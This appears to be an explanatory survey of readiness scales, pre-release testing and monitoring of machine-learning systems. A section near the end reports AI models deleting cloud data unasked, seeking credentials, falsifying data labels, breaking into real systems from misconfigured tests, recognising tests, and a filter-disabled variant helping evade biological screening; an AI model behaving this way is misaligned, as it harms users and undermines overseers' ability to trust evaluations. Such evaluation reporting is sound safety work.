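Hobbs and colleagues, whose scale for autonomous spacecraft drew on MLTRL, rate people's trust in a system separately from its technical readiness, with nine levels for each. At trust level 1, the designer finds the planned performance acceptable. The system's performance is acceptable and understandable to a tester at level 3, to an operator in simulation at level 5, and to an operator in the operational environment at level 7. Level 9 requires the whole community of operators to accept and understand the system, including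 in conditions known to cause errors.

They rate trust and readiness separately because a mismatch between the two is informative. Operators who trust a system more than its readiness warrants may rely on it in situations it can't handle, while those who trust it too little may switch off a system that works.

### The institution that receives the system

A system can be ready and have willing users, yet fail to progress because the organisation around it is not prepared. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) describe two such projects in a large public school system. All three work at a research centre of the Philippine Department of Education.

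One project estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that staff can refer children who may need help. The team visited a school, collected data and had an early model within two months. Collecting data at more schools took more than six additional months, because the team had to negotiate access at each site and the school calendar limited when it could work. The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. Before allowing a wider rollout, internal reviewers asked for limits on who could see the risk scores, measures against stigmatising labels, a formal route for referring children and a plan for changes of leadership. At the time of writing, neither system had gone beyond a limited pilot.

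From these projects Legara and colleagues derived five dimensions of what they call institutional alignment readiness:

- whether approvals, training and daily routines can accommodate the system;
- whether the institution can supply representative data;
- whether it has qualified people to review and override the outputs;
- whether there is money to run and retrain the system after the pilot;
- whether the law permits the particular use.

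These scales assess one system in one institution, because a school authority may be good at adopting technology in general but have nobody to handle the referrals that a particular model generates.

Legara and colleagues sort gaps by their consequences and deliberately give no score. A blocking gap, such as doubt about whether schools may legally share the data, stops deployment. A scoping gap, such as a shortage of trained operators, may limit the system to a pilot. Other gaps only need monitoring. The assessment ends in one of four verdicts: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment.

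The school projects make it plausible that institutions can hold back working technology. They can't test the framework, because Legara and colleagues built it from those same projects. The team wants independent groups to try it elsewhere before it is adopted generally. The paper also calls each dimension independently necessary, but it allows pilots to go ahead with some gaps open, so that claim fits a full rollout better than a pilot.

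*Reframing AI readiness* (Müller, Roth and Kreimeyer, 2026) changes the order of work. As Vasquez and colleagues summarise it, its eleven-level scale requires a team to frame the problem with people from the field, audit the data and check legal compliance before building anything. The scale is meant to prevent projects that are technically mature but fail in use.

### Two ways of combining the parts

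The unified scale of Vasquez and colleagues takes its nine levels largely from the Commission's and Lavin's versions of the TRL scale, and its dimensions from Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues. A project's rating is

$$\ell^* = \min(\ell, c_1, \dots, c_6, \rho).$$

Here $\ell$ is the level that the evidence supports, which depends mainly on whether the team tested the system on a benchmark, on real data, or in live use. Each of the six caps, $c_1$ to $c_6$, applies to one dimension and is 9 if there is no sign of a gap, 6 for a moderate gap and 4 for a serious one. The last term, $\rho$, is 7 if the system is for a regulated field and its description mentions no certification, and 9 otherwise.

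Generality affects a project's rating through $\ell$. A project gets the level that its evidence supports for the scope it claims. A doorbell tested only by day would therefore rate lower if it were sold for use at all hours than if it were sold for daytime use. A team can sometimes raise its rating by claiming a narrower scope.

Vasquez and colleagues wrote their scale so that language models could apply it to written descriptions. One model judges the evidence, and six others each look for a gap in a single dimension. Ordinary code computes the minimum. A final model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

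One of the ten theses on which they tried this described an image-processing model that its author had put on a public cloud service. The evidence model treated the service as a working prototype in its operational environment and proposed 7. Another model found a serious gap in one of the dimensions, so the calculation was

$$\ell^* = \min(7, 4, \dots) = 4.$$

No cap is lower than 4, so the other terms could not change this. The final model includes the public service as a sign of a more mature system, but the rating stayed at 4. Vasquez and colleagues consider the original 7 debatable, since a model that anyone can reach online has not necessarily had a pilot with real users. If the only problem had been a missing certificate, $\rho$ would have been 7 and the rating would have stayed at 7.

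The caps do not lower the ratings of early work. A laboratory prototype at level 4 keeps its 4 even if its team has no clear right to use the data, while a product in monitored service with the same problem falls from 9 to 4. This is reasonable if the purpose is to keep unsound systems out of service without holding up research. However, a team can reach level 4 with nothing in its rating to show that the next step is impossible.

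Guinard (2026), in *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)*, combines an average with minimum standards. The scale rates prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model, along with their tests, documentation and settings. Assessors score a prompt from 0 to 100 on five dimensions. The overall score $S$ is a weighted average of the five, with an optional deduction for results that vary between test runs. The prompt's level is the highest $n$ for which

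$$S \ge \theta_n \quad\text{and}\quad S_i \ge \delta_{i,n} \text{ for every dimension } i,$$

where $\theta_n$ is the overall score required at level $n$ and $\delta_{i,n}$ is the minimum for dimension $i$.

Guinard's example is a prompt at level 4 with an overall score of 68, against a requirement of 65:

| Dimension | Score | Minimum at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 78 | 60 |
| Resilience to changed or messy input | 83 | 60 |
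| Compliance and safety | 62 | 60 |
| Governance and traceability | 70 | 50 |
| Efficiency and cost | 55 | 40 |

Strong reliability makes up for mediocre efficiency here because both are above their minimums. Compliance is only two points above its minimum. If it fell to 59, the prompt would fail level 4 even with perfect scores on everything else. The numbers are illustrative, and Guinard leaves open how to set thresholds for different fields.

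### For and against the minimum rule

The minimum rule is close to common sense for the parts of a machine, since a radio with a dead circuit does not work however good its tuner is. The rule is less obviously suited to things like legality, staffing and training.

The best argument for using the minimum rating is that an average can hide a serious gap. Suppose a product is in live service and rates 9 on its evidence and on five of the six dimensions, but 4 on its legal right to use the data. The average of the seven ratings is 8.3, which makes the product look almost finished, although the company may not be able to sell it. The minimum is 4, and it shows which dimension needs work. Vasquez and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave a single language model all the rules at once. It tended to let impressive test results outweigh a gap stated in the description, so they do the final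 arithmetic in ordinary code.

Using the minimum also avoids double-counting when criteria overlap. Browne and Bailey, for example, count how well operators and the system work together under both justified confidence and human readiness. An average would penalise a weakness there twice, but repeating a score doesn't change the minimum.

But the rule lets one mistaken judgement decide everything. Suppose a system has no real gaps, and assessors wrongly see a gap in each dimension 10 percent of the time, independently. The chance that at least one of six dimensions drags the rating down is

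$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47.$$

When a system's overall rating is its lowest rating on any dimension, adding a dimension can lower the overall rating but never raise it. The same system will therefore tend to get a lower rating on a scale with more dimensions, which makes it risky to compare ratings from scales with different dimensions.

To guard against false alarms, Vasquez and colleagues require a quotation from the description for every cap below 9. If the description doesn't cover a dimension, the cap stays at 9. One thesis on detecting tomatoes dropped from level 5 to 4 because its author reported that the real validation images were unbalanced between classes. It would have stayed at 5 if the author had left that sentence out. A developer who knew the rule would therefore have a reason to write less about the system's weaknesses, whereas MLTRL's cards are meant to get those weaknesses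 written down.

The minimum also discards information that people need. On the two axes of Hobbs and colleagues, a spacecraft with trust 9 and readiness 3 and another with trust 3 and readiness 9 would both get a minimum of 3, although the first is dangerous and the second is only underused. It does not show how much time and money a system needs to advance, either. A field-proven system rated 4 because of a data-licensing problem may reach 7 as soon as the lawyers settle it, whereas a laboratory prototype at 4 may need years of engineering to get there. A manager planning a budget from the rating could not tell the two apart.

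Strength in one area can make up for some weaknesses in another, but not all. Careful human checking can compensate for a model that is occasionally wrong, and Browne and Bailey rely on this when they suggest that analysts double-check an imperfect intelligence assistant. But checking cannot make unlawful data lawful. A strict minimum is right for legal gaps but too harsh for many others, which is a good reason to sort gaps by their consequences, as Legara and colleagues do. Their approach depends more on the assessors' judgement and gives a funder no single number for comparing projects.

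Anyone who uses the lowest rating as the overall rating should publish the separate ratings and the reason for the lowest one. The classifier by Vasquez and colleagues records which cap decided the rating and the passage that triggered it, so a team can see what to fix, or dispute the passage if it disagrees.

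## Tests before release and how much they can show

Every readiness scale depends on test results, whether it gives one number or a separate rating for each dimension. For most machine-learning systems, teams check the data, try the model on stored cases and run it on live traffic, in roughly that order. In MLTRL, most of this work falls at levels 6 to 8.

### Checking the data

A data check compares incoming data with a schema, a written list of what the data should look like. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a guide by five Google engineers, gives the example that an adult's height should be between one and ten feet. It suggests basing the schema on statistics from the training data, then correcting it with knowledge of the subject. Software can then flag any batch that doesn't match the schema. If a supplier switched from feet to centimetres, for example, a height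 of 170 would be flagged.

A schema check misses data that look normal but have changed in meaning. Suppose a shop's fraud model uses the hour of each purchase, and the data supplier switches from local to universal time. Every value still lies between 0 and 23, but a noon purchase in Tokyo now appears to have happened at 3 a.m.

A related fault, called training/serving skew, arises when one program prepares the inputs for training and another prepares them in service. The two should give identical values for the same case but often don't. Engineers look for skew by logging a sample of live inputs and comparing them with the training versions. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that skew had caused production problems for many of them, yet few had a test for it.

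Teams that worked only with images or audio told the interviewers that many of the data tests did not apply to them. Breck and colleagues recommend that such teams look through the raw data by hand. If every "no person" photograph in the doorbell's training set came from the same empty porch, the model might have learned to recognise the porch.

### Trials on stored cases

Scoring slices of the test data separately catches failures that don't show in the overall score. Breck and colleagues give the example of a new model that improves accuracy by 1 percent worldwide but lowers it by 50 percent in one country. They suggest two limits for each slice, such as an error rate below 5 percent and a change of less than 1 percent from the last release.

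Slicing misses any group that nobody thought to separate. One Google team had no way to notice poor predictions confined to a single country, and relied heavily on its own members' use of the product. Another was confident its speech system could not be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers". The team changed its mind when the interviewers asked how well the system understood African American Vernacular English.

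Critical scenarios are specific situations in which a failure would have serious consequences, and the system has to handle each of them. For the doorbell, one might be a visitor who has collapsed on the step. Such a case is so rare that failing it would barely change the average score. Testing critical scenarios misses any that are not on the list, and passing one staged collapse is weak evidence that the camera would handle others.

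Scoring each version on the same golden dataset catches a new version that has lost an ability the old one had. Breck and colleagues recommend a tight limit on the difference from the previous version, to stop sudden drops, and a looser absolute limit, to stop slow decline. Both are needed. Ten releases that each lose half a percentage point would all pass a one-point limit on the difference but lose five points in total. The golden dataset misses drift because its cases never change. For example, a doorbell's golden photographs from 2023 don't include the delivery robots that have started coming to the door since then.

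Metamorphic tests need no labels, which avoids the cost of labelling. The doorbell's maker could take thousands of unlabelled photographs, mirror each one from left to right and run both versions through the model. Nobody has to know whether a photograph shows a person, because the two answers should agree either way. Disagreement would show that the model relies on something irrelevant, such as which side of the picture the door is on. But the test would probably miss a model that mistakes coat stands for people, because the same mistake would probably appear in both versions, and it would always miss a model that answers "person" to every photograph.

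Stress tests impose harsher conditions than the team expects in normal use. Testers may blur the images, cut off part of the data or send thousands of requests at once. These tests show where performance collapses, but if testers vary only one condition at a time, they can miss failures caused by a combination of mild problems, such as a slightly dirty lens, a slow network and dim light at dusk.

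### Trials on live traffic

A shadow deployment reveals differences between stored data and the real stream. For example, the doorbell's test photographs may have come straight from the sensor, while the live ones arrive compressed and late. But since nobody acts on the model's output, the team cannot learn how people would respond to it. Lavin and colleagues describe one such response in their brain-tissue project, where pathologists might begin to send the system mainly the slides they found difficult, so that its inputs would differ from the training data.

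In a canary release, the team moves users to the new version gradually, as long as nothing goes wrong. Breck and colleagues give an example of a problem this catches. Engineers rewrite a basic operation in the software that trains models, but the servers still have the old version and cannot load the new model. Most offline tests would miss this mismatch because they run on the engineers' own machines.

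A small canary release is likely to miss rare faults. Suppose one alert in 10,000 crashes the app, and the canary users receive 10,000 alerts between them. The chance that none of them sees a crash is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

The method is also easy to skip without the right tools. Google teams that used it generally had a release system that made it simple. One team without such a system tried it once and found it so painful that they would never try it again.

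An A/B test assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares an outcome that matters, such as how many households keep their alerts switched on. It catches a model that scores better on stored data but is no better for its users. Breck and colleagues also use A/B tests to check whether the score on stored data tracks outcomes for users. A team deliberately releases a slightly worse model to a small group and checks whether their outcomes get worse too. Releasing older models in the same way shows how quickly a model goes stale.

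An A/B test misses harm that takes longer than the experiment to appear and harm to people whose outcomes nobody records. For example, a doorbell that annoyed neighbours by filming their front gardens could still score better than the alternative on every measure taken from its owners.

### Google's ML Test Score

Breck and colleagues turned 28 such checks into a score. There are seven in each of four sections:

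| Section | Examples of what the seven tests cover |
|---|---|
| Data | A schema, the usefulness of each input, privacy controls |
| Model | Slices, comparison with a simpler model, fairness to different groups |
| Infrastructure | Reproducible training, a test of the whole pipeline, canary releases, a way to return to the previous model |
| Monitoring | Changes in data sources, training/serving skew, the age of the model, the quality of live predictions |

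For each test, a team gets half a point for running it by hand and circulating the documented results, or a full point if a system runs it automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up the points in each of the four sections, and the lowest sum is the final score. If the doorbell's maker has 4 for data, 3 for the model, 5 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring, its score is 0.5, and further work on infrastructure would not raise it.

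A score of 0 means that the system is more of a research project than a product. A system that scores above 0 and up to 1 may have serious gaps in reliability. Systems between 2 and 3 are reasonably tested, those between 3 and 5 have strong automated testing fit for critical uses, and those above 5 are exceptional.

These bands do not quite match the points, because a team that runs all 28 tests by hand and automates none gets 3.5 in every section, which puts its final score in the band for strong automated testing. Teams also earn points for running a test whatever the result. Breck and colleagues tell teams to fix whatever fails, but a team that documented 28 failures would score the same as one that documented 28 passes. They calibrated the bands on Google's own systems and report that the scores fit other impressions of those systems, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with later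 faults.

The checklist was clearly useful. In a survey of several dozen Google teams, no more than 80 percent used any one of its tests. One team discovered during its interview that the thousand-line file of code producing its inputs had no tests.

The ML Test Score was written when most machine-learning products predicted a label or a number. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which proposes automatic release checks for applications built on language models, notes that the score does not address challenges specific to generative AI. Newer schemes like this one mostly add to Google's list rather than replace it. Data checks and canary releases still apply, but teams also have to judge the quality of generated text.

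### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has passed every one of $n$ trials. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians commonly take as an upper bound the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good once there are more than a few dozen trials.

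| Trials, all clean | Highest failure rate the record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent |

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a team needs about 3,000 test cases with no failures. If one of $n$ cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$, so the team needs about 4,700 cases to make the same claim.

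A single successful demonstration shows very little about how often a system will fail, yet the middle levels of NASA's scale require demonstrations. This is less of a problem for a radio, because engineers also know the physics that makes it work and can measure how much margin each part has. Learned models usually lack such a theory, so the evidence for their reliability depends more on the number of trials.

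The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If 300 of the 3,000 photographs handled without failure show dark doorsteps, those 300 alone cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 percent in the dark, ten times the overall bound. The bound also requires independent trials. If most failures depend on the doorstep, 3,000 frames from ten doorsteps are closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

### Judging generated answers

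Generative models produce text, images or code, so there is seldom a single correct output to compare with. A common solution is to have a second language model grade the outputs against a rubric, a written set of marking criteria. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, recommends a separate rubric for each quality, because a rubric that mixes several produces inconsistent scores. One rubric covers only whether the response addresses the user's intent, another whether it contains factual errors, and another whether it breaks a safety rule. The grading model gives a 0 or a 1 on each.

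The rubrics also need checking, particularly when a model has written them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews several studies of this. Zhang and colleagues found that model-written rubrics reward surface features such as format and length, and neglect whether a task is feasible or an answer is safe. Extra computing power did not close the gap. Siro and colleagues found that each model wrote consistent rubrics, but that the rubrics differed considerably between models. The review concludes that a bad rubric may do more harm than having no rubric.

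A careless grader also weakens a clean record. If it notices only a fraction $s$ of the failures, the bound on the failure rate becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

If a grader that notices half of all failures finds none in 3,000 answers, the team can claim a failure rate below one in 500, not the one in 1,000 that a perfect grader would support. The team can estimate $s$, the share of failures the grader notices, only by having people mark a sample of failures themselves.

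### When the same task ends differently

A language model can give different answers to the same request, and the differences grow when it works as an agent, which takes a series of actions such as searching files and running programs. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, with independent runs, completes eight in a row with probability

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

To get through eight runs 95 percent of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.4 percent on each.

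An agent that averages 90 percent may also complete nine tasks out of ten every time and the tenth never. It then has a 90 percent chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row, and its user can learn which tasks not to give it. One run of each task cannot distinguish this agent from one that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task, so testers have to repeat tasks.

The same arithmetic helps attackers, who need to succeed only once. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of such attacks, up from 96.23 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 18 attempts at the earlier rate and about 330 at the later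 one. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer. For attempts to talk the model into harmful help over several turns, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it resists all $n$ attempts.

### Replaying past work

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models in Codex, its coding agent. The testers kept each conversation up to the final turn and had the new model redo that turn, while another model simulated what the files and programs would return. This resembles a shadow deployment, but testers cannot simply record an agent's actions alongside the real ones, because those actions change what happens next.

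A monitor then graded each outcome and flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The gap is too wide to plausibly be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching out passwords and other credentials.

OpenAI also tested how realistic the replays were by asking a model to guess which of two versions was the original. The model chose GPT-6 Astra's replay 42.6 percent of the time, close to but below the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart.

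Testers running replays or outside tests have to specify which parts of the system are switched on. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio describes an early variant of the next version that, with its external filters disabled, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every such request.

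Agents also need a test environment that someone has verified is isolated. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that misconfigured cybersecurity tests had let its models break into real outside systems.

### When a model recognises the test

People behave differently when they know an examiner is watching, and a language model may do the same when it recognises a test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. If a model acts more carefully when it recognises a test, its test results will look better than its work in service.

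Testers usually measure whether a model recognizes a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In OpenAI's replays, GPT-6 Astra made such remarks in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI repeated its comparison without the tasks on which either model had shown signs of recognition, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Recognition is therefore a less likely explanation for the improvement, though the check misses any suspicions the models didn't write down.

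Recognition was more common in tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. On its own, this second result would put the failure rate below about 0.015 percent. The rate without the explanation was about 11 times that limit, so the limit applies only to the prompt that included the explanation.

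Apollo also found that the model remarked on being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because it had only three days for testing. If the model recognised the test in 41.1 percent of the 20,000 clean runs, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only about 11,800 runs would count as evidence and the bound would rise from 0.015 to about 0.025 percent.

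That correction is modest, but it covers only cases where the model wrote that it recognised a test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports more signs of recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. He argues that the earlier model already recognised tests without mentioning it, and that testers should assume future versions always will unless OpenAI changes course. If a model always recognised tests and its behaviour depended on that recognition, even a million test runs without a failure would put no limit on its failure rate in service.

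## Monitoring a system after release

Monitoring means checking how a system performs for as long as it stays in service. The team needs a record of what the system did and a way to find out what it should have done, which is usually much harder to get.

### What to log

| Record | For the doorbell | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The photograph, or a summary such as its brightness, and the time | To compare live data with training data |
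| Outputs | "Person" or "no person", and how confident the model was | To score the answer later, and to notice if the share of alerts changes |
| Versions | The model, the app, the camera's software and the alert threshold | To see which change came just before a decline |
| User actions | Whether the household opened, ignored or corrected the alert | As weak evidence of whether the alert was right |
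| Labels | Who or what was at the door, and when somebody found out | To measure accuracy |

All five records for a case need the same identifier. Otherwise nobody can match a label that arrives in March with an answer the model gave in January.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical difficulties of monitoring. The report was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. Logs are often fragmented because a system that runs across many servers leaves parts of the record in different places. They can also contain private information, for example when people use a language model for therapy. A team can protect privacy by storing summaries instead of the original inputs, but then nobody can label the original cases later.

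User actions are a biased source of feedback. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. With the doorbell, a household can correct a false alert but seldom learns about a visitor the camera missed, so its corrections provide almost no information about missed visitors.

### Late and missing labels

A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults. The latest accuracy figure for its model then covers decisions from a year ago, so concept drift that begins this January may not show up in that figure until next January.

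The correct labels for some predictions never arrive. For example, a bank that blocks a payment as fraudulent may never find out whether it was genuine. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists missing labels among the main obstacles to detecting problems. These include labels removed by a corrective action, as in the bank's case.

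A system can also change the outcome it predicts. If a hospital model warns that a patient will deteriorate, and the patient recovers because staff treated them, the log will contain a warning with no deterioration, just as it would for a false alarm.

### Measuring accuracy when labels arrive

Once labels arrive, the team can compare the model's recent accuracy with its accuracy at release. It needs enough cases to tell a real decline from bad luck. To detect a fall in accuracy from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it needs about

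$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

labelled cases. Here $z_\alpha = 1.645$ limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90 to 85 percent, $n$ is about 250. For a fall to 88 percent it is about 1,470.

The cases must be a random sample of the live ones, because a sample of complaints would overrepresent errors. To detect the same fall among photographs taken at dusk, the team needs 250 of those. If one photograph in ten is taken at dusk, that requires a random sample of about 2,500.

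If a team repeats this test after every new label, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises well above 5 percent. Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. In a widely used one, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, the team keeps a running score that starts at zero and can't go below it. To detect the same fall from 90 to 85 percent accuracy, the team adds $\ln(0.15/0.10) \approx 0.41$ for each wrong answer and subtracts $\ln(0.90/0.85) \approx 0.06$ for each right one. At 90 percent accuracy the score keeps dropping back to zero, while at 85 percent it tends to climb.

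Suppose the team raises an alarm when the score reaches 4. While accuracy stays at 90 percent, a false alarm occurs about once in 6,000 cases on average. If accuracy falls, the average wait for an alarm is about 265 cases at 85 percent and about 50 at 70 percent. Testing separate batches of 250 cases gives a similar rate of false alarms, but it can't detect a large drop in accuracy until the current batch is full.

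### Watching the inputs

Inputs are available at once, so most teams watch them first. The population stability index (PSI) compares the distribution of an input in service with a reference, usually the training data. The team divides the input's possible values into groups and calculates each group's expected share $e_i$ in the reference and its actual share $a_i$ in the live data. Then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

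No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. If the doorbell's photographs shift towards the evening, the calculation might look like this:

| Light | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| Dusk | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dark | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed and one above 0.25 means a large shift, so the team would probably take no action here.

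The rule ignores the number of cases. Even without drift, an index from $n$ live cases in $k$ groups averages about $(k-1)/n$, which is already 0.1 with ten groups and 90 cases. A test of statistical significance allows for sample size, but with many cases it can flag shifts so small that they would hardly ever matter. With three groups and 10,000 cases, for example, an index of only 0.001 is significant at the 5 percent level. A sensible monitor uses both and reacts only to shifts that are large as well as significant.

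Neither measure shows whether a shift does any harm. When the doorbell's share of dark photographs rose from 10 to 50 percent in winter, the index was about 0.88 and the model's accuracy fell by ten points. If the model had been equally accurate in both kinds of light, the index would still have been about 0.88, but accuracy would not have changed.

Concept drift can make a spam filter less accurate without raising the index. If scams replace the genuine parcel-fee texts one for one, the mix of messages stays the same and the index is zero, but the filter is now wrong about nearly all of these texts.

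Teams usually calculate the index for one input at a time, so they can also miss a change in how inputs combine. For example, a shop may get as many large orders and as many foreign orders as before, but more of the large orders may now come from abroad.

Naveed and colleagues found that input drift was among the properties systems monitored most often. Only two of their 94 sources covered concept drift, which usually requires labels to detect.

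### Estimating accuracy without labels

Many models give a confidence with each answer. If the confidences are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time, their average is an estimate of accuracy. Suppose the doorbell is 95 percent confident about 600 of 1,000 photographs and 80 percent confident about the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 0.89.$$

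If only 300 photographs of the first kind and 700 of the second arrive the next month, the estimate falls to 84.5 percent before anyone has labelled any of them.

This works only while the model stays calibrated, and concept drift breaks that calibration. The spam filter would be as confident about the fraudulent parcel texts as it was about the genuine ones, so its estimated accuracy would not change.

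*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes another method, which measures disagreement among extra models that all fit the original data. If they disagree much more on live cases than on familiar ones, the training data no longer determine the answer, and the deployed model is probably making more mistakes. In trials on image and healthcare data, the method could detect harmful shifts without reacting to harmless ones, although its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. It would probably also miss the parcel texts, since models that learned the old pattern would all give the same outdated answer.

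A third approach is to produce substitute labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a scheme by Coombs and colleagues for medical imaging. A language model extracts a diagnosis from each de-identified radiology report. The monitor compares these diagnoses with the imaging model's answers at each hospital. Staff inspect the cases where the two differ and feed the confirmed results back into the monitoring.

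The review warns that the labelling model also makes mistakes. Suppose it gets 5 percent of yes-or-no diagnoses wrong at random. An imaging model that is 90 percent accurate will then agree with the substitute labels only 86 percent of the time:

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

At 85 percent accuracy, agreement would be 81.5 percent. The five-point fall in accuracy lowers agreement by only 4.5 points, and detecting it takes about 400 cases instead of 250. Non-random errors are a greater danger. If radiologists tend to accept what the imaging model suggests, their reports will agree with it even when it is wrong.

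### Choosing when to raise an alarm

A team that monitors 50 inputs in each of two countries can easily run 100 checks a day. At the 5 percent significance level, it will get about five false alarms a day when nothing is wrong. Naveed and colleagues found that badly set thresholds wear out engineers, who stop responding to alerts.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the checks, so that each runs at the 0.05 percent level. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then about 5 percent. But each check becomes less sensitive, so detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent takes about 660 labelled cases instead of 250. Most teams would do better to run fewer checks and choose ones they would act on. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to do when a monitor found an anomaly.

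*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends a surveillance plan that specifies in advance the measures, the patient groups, the smallest sample that gives a stable estimate, how often someone will review the results, and what happens when a measure crosses its threshold. The guide suggests monthly reviews for routine monitoring.

The model documentation in *SMART*, a template for clinical AI, includes an example monitoring plan. Under this plan, staff review the model every quarter and validate it again if its AUROC falls below 0.72 or if the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10 percent. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

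Thresholds like these have to allow for ordinary variation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, describes a COVID-19 model whose AUROC averaged about 0.70 during its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 over shorter stretches. An alarm for values below 0.70 would have gone off at least once, even though there was no sign of a lasting decline.

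### When only the prevalence changes

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common the condition is, even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. For example, a model that flags scans for urgent review might have a sensitivity of 80 percent (the share of true cases it flags) and a specificity of 90 percent (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). The hospital then moves it from a specialist clinic, where 20 percent of patients have the condition, to a general ward, where 5 percent do.

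| Per 1,000 patients | Clinic, 20 percent | Ward, 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67 percent | 30 percent |
| Overall accuracy | 88 percent | 89.5 percent |

Two thirds of alarms are correct in the clinic, but most are wrong on the ward, so the staff there may start to ignore them. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, because more of the ward's patients are healthy and the model is better at recognising healthy patients than sick ones. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would therefore show an improvement.

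The AUROC would not change either, since it depends only on how the model ranks patients with and without the condition. This is a good reason for the separate prevalence trigger in the *SMART* example. However, if the trigger's 10 percent threshold means percentage points, a condition that affects 5 percent of patients could disappear without setting it off.

A team that tracks sensitivity and specificity separately can tell a change in prevalence from a change in the model. To measure sensitivity, the team has to label some of the cases the model did not flag, which are the cases people are least likely to check.

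### How fast models age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure ageing across many models. The team trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from hospital operations, transport, finance and weather, then measured how the errors changed with time since training. Quality declined in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset. Because the team used historical data and did not retrain the models, the result shows how common ageing is when nobody intervenes, but not how often products in service get worse.

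There is less evidence on whether monitoring helps. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported an evaluation in live production. Most of the 45 were industry sources such as vendors' websites. One vendor cited use by more than 4,000 teams, but that figure doesn't show whether the tool catches faults.

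### Language-model services that change without notice

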